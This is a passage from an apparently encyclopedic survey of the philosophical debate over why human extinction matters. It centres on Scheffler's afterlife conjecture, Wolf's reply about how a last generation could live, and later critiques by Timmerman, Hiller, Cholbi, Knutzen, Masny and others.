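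The lectures also suggest a way to resist Wolf's appeal to rationality. Most of us take comfort in thinking that people we love will outlive us and remember us for a while. Somebody might call this irrational, because those people will die too. Scheffler replies that if we make no error of reasoning and believe nothing false, it is unclear what we are doing wrong. He could defend our attitude to extinction in the same way. We want humanity to last a long time, and that wish is sensible even though humanity won't last forever.

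This seems right about the wish but less convincing as a defence of despair. If the political philosopher gives up because she believes her articles have become worthless, and they haven't, she does believe something false.

### Grief without giving up

Timmerman accepts that the last generation would have good reason to grieve, but he thinks their lives could still be as good as they had expected. He compares them to the Griswolds, a family who spend years studying art history before a trip to Paris, only for the Louvre to burn down the night before their visit. They are right to be upset, but they go on bike tours and visit Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the Louvre. Timmerman thinks people can reasonably lament losing the particular goods they had counted on, especially goods as central to their plans as having children, even if other things make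 up for the loss. They can also reasonably lament that the world will contain much less good than they had expected, whether or not anyone alive is worse off.

Timmerman gives several reasons to think that most people could make up for the loss. There would be new work, for instance for therapists and career-change advisers. People could stop making sacrifices for later generations, a possibility Wolf also mentions in a footnote. A cancer researcher could turn to fighting global poverty, where Timmerman thinks she might save hundreds of lives. He also cites Wolf's suggestion that people might find solidarity with strangers in recognising that they are "all in this together".

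The poverty example is less helpful than it looks, because the researcher could have switched to fighting poverty before the bad news. The comparison mainly shows that her earlier choice wasn't the best one available. Timmerman would reply that he is comparing her new life with the one she had expected, and that it may be no worse. That is fair, but someone whose long-term project was already the most valuable work they could do might have nothing equally good to switch to.

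There is some evidence that people recover from terrible losses. In a footnote, Scheffler discusses an article by the philosopher Dan Moller, who draws on findings that people are surprisingly resilient after the death of a spouse or partner. Scheffler points out that Moller deals with losses that have already happened, while he himself is asking about responses to losses people expect. This is a real difference, but in the infertility scenario the loss of children would soon be a fact of daily life, so Moller's findings seem at least somewhat relevant.

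Moller doesn't entirely welcome this resilience. He thinks it may show that we fail to register how much the people we loved were worth, and that we have reason to regret this. The same could be true of a last generation who recovered too easily. If they went back to their concerts and dinner parties because they had stopped thinking about the end of humanity, they would be coping without reacting well. Wolf's advice is more demanding. She wants people to carry on because they see that beauty, wisdom and helping each other are still worth their time.

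Timmerman qualifies his optimism by assuming that society doesn't collapse, that most people have many years left, and that as many people are alive when the news comes as are alive now. He also accepts that worthwhile projects would become fewer as the population shrank. A forty-year-old who heard the news could have decades of useful work ahead, but one of the last few people alive, old and with hardly anyone left to help or talk to, might have very little.

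## What the exchange shows about why extinction matters

Extinction wouldn't be a small loss even if, as Wolf's advice to the last generation suggests, people could still lead meaningful lives at the end. We may want humanity to continue for reasons that have little to do with how our own lives go. So her advice needn't make us worry less about extinction, even if it suggests that we could learn to live with the loss of the future.

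### Two reasons to want a future

Scheffler gives two reasons why humanity's survival matters to us. Many of our activities would lose their point without it, and we also care about it "in its own right". The mineral in his earlier example would matter to us only because our activities needed it, so a substitute would do just as well, but few people think of future generations that way.

If Wolf is right that art, scholarship and care would keep their point without a human future, then fewer of our activities depend on that future than Scheffler thought. But even if she is right about all of them, and everyone in the infertility scenario gets over the shock and lives well to the end, there would still be nobody after them. People who wanted humanity to continue for its own sake would have lost what they wanted. Their living well wouldn't show that extinction didn't matter, just as a widow's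 building a good life doesn't show that her husband's death didn't matter.

Scheffler holds that "the afterlife matters to us whether there will be an afterlife or not". He argues that people would hardly despair over the end of humanity if they didn't care about it. This argument relies on the afterlife conjecture, but it requires only serious grief, so Wolf's doubts about lasting despair don't weaken it. Wolf agrees that people would be unhappy. Some would be grieving for their cancelled plans, but it is hard to believe that this would explain all of their unhappiness.

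According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf ends her essay by reminding readers that believing in a collective afterlife should give them "renewed vigor to care about the future". The words are the blogger's, and the summary doesn't give Wolf's reasons. The ending fits the rest of her argument, though, because someone who thinks the last generation could cope can still hope that it won't come soon. Scheffler warns that people who expect to survive their own deaths may accept the end of life on earth too readily. Wolf's reassurance could have the same effect on readers, and her ending may help prevent that.

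### Strangers and our own survival

Scheffler also thinks the afterlife conjecture reveals limits to our egoism. Everyone alive today will be dead before long, and nobody treats this as an emergency. In the infertility scenario nobody dies any earlier, yet we would regard it as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival. In his short popular essay *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously* (2017), he admits that this may seem astonishing and says it is true even of "complete strangers".

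Scheffler's main point is that our ability to care about our projects depends more on humanity's survival than on our own, not that most of us would work harder to save future strangers than to save ourselves. He says we overlook this dependence because we take humanity's survival for granted, whereas we are all familiar with the fear of death. Wolf objects that people could go on caring about most things without a human future. If she is right, they depend on future strangers less than Scheffler thinks.

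Scheffler then offers a case in which we might also be more *motivated* to save humanity than ourselves. You can either die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer but alone, because everyone else dies at once. Scheffler would choose to die sooner without hesitating. He warns against calling this altruism, because he would rather die with everybody else than live on as the only human. To him, a world without other people would contain almost nothing of value, so his choice may mostly show how much we need company.

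Niko Kolodny suggested a variant that avoids this problem, in which you can either die sooner and save humanity or live to old age and have humanity perish when you do. Anyone who still chooses the shorter life isn't doing so to avoid being alone. But in this variant, as in the doomsday scenario, people you love may die young. A choice between a shorter life and universal infertility would be cleaner. Much would then depend on how much shorter the life would be, as many people might give up a week for humanity's future but not thirty years.

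If Scheffler is right that a worthwhile life depends on confidence in humanity's survival, even a selfish person might give up a year of life so that strangers could be born, because they would want their remaining years to be worth living. If Wolf is right that those years could be worthwhile anyway, this selfish motive is weaker. A person who accepted Wolf's view and still gave up the year would probably care about humanity for its own sake. Wolf's objection therefore makes it easier to recognise the unselfish concern that Scheffler was looking for.

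Scheffler hopes that recognising our dependence on future generations will change how we act. Discussions of future generations usually emphasise their dependence on us and our duties to them, which can seem like a burden, but he prefers to see opportunities. Although we can't survive our own deaths, we can do something about climate change and nuclear proliferation.

### Apples and oranges

Hiller argues that Scheffler's comparison can't show whether we care more about future generations or about our own survival. We already know that we will die, so in the infertility scenario our lives are short and nobody comes after us. Perhaps only the combination is catastrophic.

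Hiller illustrates this with invented values. A world where the people alive now live indefinitely and later generations also exist is worth 11,000 to us. A world with ordinary lifespans and later generations, as we have now, is worth 10,000, and one with ordinary lifespans but no later generations is worth 100. Losing our indefinite lifespans lowers the value by 1,000, and then losing future generations lowers it by 9,900. So it looks as if future generations matter almost ten times as much to us as living indefinitely.

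This calculation assumes that two goods together are worth the sum of what each is worth separately. To show why that can be false, Hiller imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Either kind of fruit alone would keep the traveller alive.

| | Both goods | After the first loss | After both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives | 11,000 | 10,000, without indefinitely long lives | 100 |
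| Fruit | 110 | 100, without apples | 0 |

If the apples go bad first, the traveller loses 10, then another 100 when the oranges go bad. The second loss is larger because nothing is left to replace the oranges, so it doesn't show that oranges are ten times as valuable as apples. If the oranges had gone bad first, the apples would have kept the traveller alive, and the same arithmetic would have made apples look more valuable.

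Scheffler's comparison always removes humanity's future after our own survival, because our deaths are already certain. A fair comparison needs a fourth value, for a world where the people alive now live indefinitely but nobody else is ever born. If that value were 10,500, we would prefer that world to the present one, so our own survival would matter more to us than future generations, even though Hiller's three numbers would not change.

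Hiller suspects that most people would choose the long lives. We love particular people who are alive now, but we wouldn't think it a tragedy if one set of future people existed instead of another equally large and happy set. Those who expect an endless life to become tedious might choose differently.

Scheffler could reply that we can't live indefinitely, so we should ask how much we care about the future given that we will die. Hiller rejects this reply because Scheffler claims to uncover values that our everyday behaviour hides, and our choices in other circumstances might uncover deeper ones. Perhaps we care about other people only because our own lives are so short.

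Hiller compares this with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue struggling pigs and then said he had acted selfishly, because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that it wouldn't have bothered Lincoln unless he already cared about the pigs. Hiller adds that if Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to stop caring, we might doubt that he really valued them.

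Hiller is right about the arithmetic, but this further suggestion is less convincing. Somebody with few relatives may care more about their friends than they would in a large family, and their affection is still real. The pill test may even help Scheffler, because people who learned that humanity was about to end would probably not think that a pill to make them indifferent had solved the problem. In Hiller's own example, the loss of future generations also takes away 99% of the value that people with ordinary lifespans place on their world. Hiller chose the numbers to fit Scheffler's intuitions, so they don't prove that the loss would be this large. But the example shows that someone can accept the objection and still think that humanity's future matters enormously to mortal people.

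The evidence on how much people care about future generations is mixed. Hiller cites a large economic literature on how heavily people discount benefits to later generations, and sees the same neglect in our response to climate change. But psychologists since Erik Erikson have studied generativity, a concern for coming generations that tends to deepen later in life.

### Other explanations of our dismay

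If extinction would appal us, the reason might be something other than the absence of future people. Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, questions whether the doomsday scenario supports Scheffler's thesis and suggests that Scheffler underestimates how much a good ending matters. A reader can hate the last chapter of a novel without wishing the novel were longer. Similarly, someone might be horrified by an asteroid that kills everybody but not mind if humanity came to a peaceful end.

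The infertility scenario is less violent than the doomsday scenario, but a dwindling population of old people is not a good ending either. To test whether we are dismayed only because the ending is bad, we would have to imagine humanity ending early but well, perhaps with a contented last generation that had finished most of what it wanted to do. If that still dismayed us, we would be reacting to more than a bad ending.

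Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees with Scheffler that we have reason to hope for a human future but disagrees about what this hope shows. Scheffler thinks it suggests that we care about more than experiences and more than good consequences. Cholbi replies that people who cared only about experiences could be just as distressed by the prospect of extinction, because the last generation would see their projects fail, grieve for one another and face especially harrowing deaths. People who cared only about consequences could also want humanity to survive, since a longer history would probably contain more of what is good.

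Concern for the last generation explains some of our horror at extinction, but it is a poor reason to want humanity to last longer. There will be a last generation whenever humanity ends, so delaying extinction changes who suffers without preventing the suffering. And if Wolf is right about how well those people could live, there would be less suffering to worry about.

Appealing to consequences does better here, because it can explain why a later end is preferable. But it supports a longer future only if that future would be good. Cholbi imagines that we could save humanity from dying out, but that environmental damage would leave later generations with lives barely worth living. He thinks no reasonable person would ignore this when deciding what to do.

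Cholbi also finds something "strangely egoistic" in Scheffler's account. Scheffler says we want a personal connection with the future, so that the world after our deaths seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Cholbi takes this to mean that we need later generations to complete our own life stories. Some people don't think of their lives as stories, and they could want humanity to survive simply because the world would be better for it. This is a reasonable criticism of the party image, but it doesn't apply to everything Scheffler says, since he also thinks people want the things they value to last.

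### Attachment to humanity

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Hiller reports that he argues there that concern for future generations expresses a love of humanity and enriches the people who feel it. According to a 2020 essay in the New Statesman, Scheffler holds that we are already committed to posterity because we see ourselves as part of a procession of generations. The essay's evidence includes the grief that many people feel about the climate crisis.

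In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, a review of the earlier book, Metz (2016) had already recommended a similar approach. Metz thinks the best reason to care about humanity's fate is our attachment to it rather than our contribution to it. This seems a good way to avoid Wolf's objection. If meaning came only from contributing to something, helping people already alive might be enough, as her examples of care suggest. But attachment to humanity gives us a reason to regret its end even when we have plenty of useful work to do.

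However, love of humanity may not be so different from more familiar reasons to care about extinction. Hiller cites a review in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that Scheffler's arguments, at their best, are closer to classical utilitarianism than he supposes. Utilitarians want the future to contain as much happiness as possible, and someone who loves humanity will presumably want future people to be happy too. The two views differ most clearly if another species could be equally happy in our place. Scheffler says in a footnote to his lectures that such successors might be some consolation, but he doubts that they would seem just as good to us.

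### Meaning for humanity as a whole

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, objects that Scheffler's account emphasises preserving what we value and gives no importance to progress as such. A person attached to humanity might be content for it to stay much as it is. But when people imagine extinction, they may also think that humanity isn't finished yet. Knutzen explains this thought by extending the idea of meaning from a person's life to human history.

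Knutzen's main example is science, which can progress over many generations towards its goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen compares such a project to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. Art is different because it has no obvious goal. It might be good to keep making art, but Knutzen's argument is about the value of progress towards a goal.

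This kind of meaning differs from happiness and from the meaning found in many individual lives. Knutzen imagines that cultural progress stops a million years from now. People might still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and their lives might be full of meaning, but humanity's history would no longer be developing. Similarly, Wolf could be right that the last generation's lives would be meaningful, and extinction could still cut short something meaningful that no single life contains.

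One worry is that progress might be valuable only because it benefits people. Knutzen considers a chain of lights, passed from person to person, that forms a beautiful pattern visible only from space. Making the pattern is pointless if nobody sees it or gains anything from taking part. Knutzen replies that science is different, because people pursue it for the sake of understanding and can find meaning in taking part. The reply is fair, but it makes the value of progress depend more on what individuals get out of it than the relay race suggests.

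Knutzen draws on Wolf's work but doesn't apply her theory in detail. Masny (2025) does so in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, which asks what would follow if humanity, like a person in Wolf's account, got meaning from active and loving engagement in worthwhile projects. Knutzen and Masny, not Wolf, extend the account to humanity, and Masny relies on Wolf's general writings about meaning, not on her doomsday essay.

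Masny disagrees with Knutzen on three points. Knutzen's reason to avoid extinction would disappear if humanity ever completed science and its other projects. Masny replies that Wolf counts activities that can continue indefinitely, such as making art, as well as tasks that can be finished, such as building the Sagrada Família in Barcelona.

Knutzen also accepts that his reason wouldn't apply if humanity had never started any such projects. But Wolf thinks that someone with a meaningless life has a reason to find something worthwhile to do. Masny infers that an entirely idle humanity would have a reason to start some projects, and therefore to survive long enough to do so.

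The third disagreement is about whether the length of history matters in itself. Knutzen thinks it does for meaning, though not for happiness. Masny imagines two futures in which billions of people complete science through equal effort, one in fifty years and the other in five thousand. The two futures seem equally meaningful, so a long future is valuable mainly because difficult projects usually take a long time.

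Masny's examples also include moral projects, such as abolishing slavery and improving people's welfare. These seem less convincing as reasons to keep humanity going, because a world without people has no slavery or hunger. Knutzen similarly says that feeding the hungry is no reason to continue the human story, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. So caring for others could give the last generation's lives meaning, as Wolf says, without giving anyone a reason to want more generations.

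Another difficulty is that, in Wolf's own view, a person whose life is meaningful enough may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning to it. Masny allows that the same could be true of humanity, and leaves open when, if ever, humanity's history would be meaningful enough. Someone who thought it already was would need a different reason to want humanity to continue, such as love for humanity or the happiness of future people.
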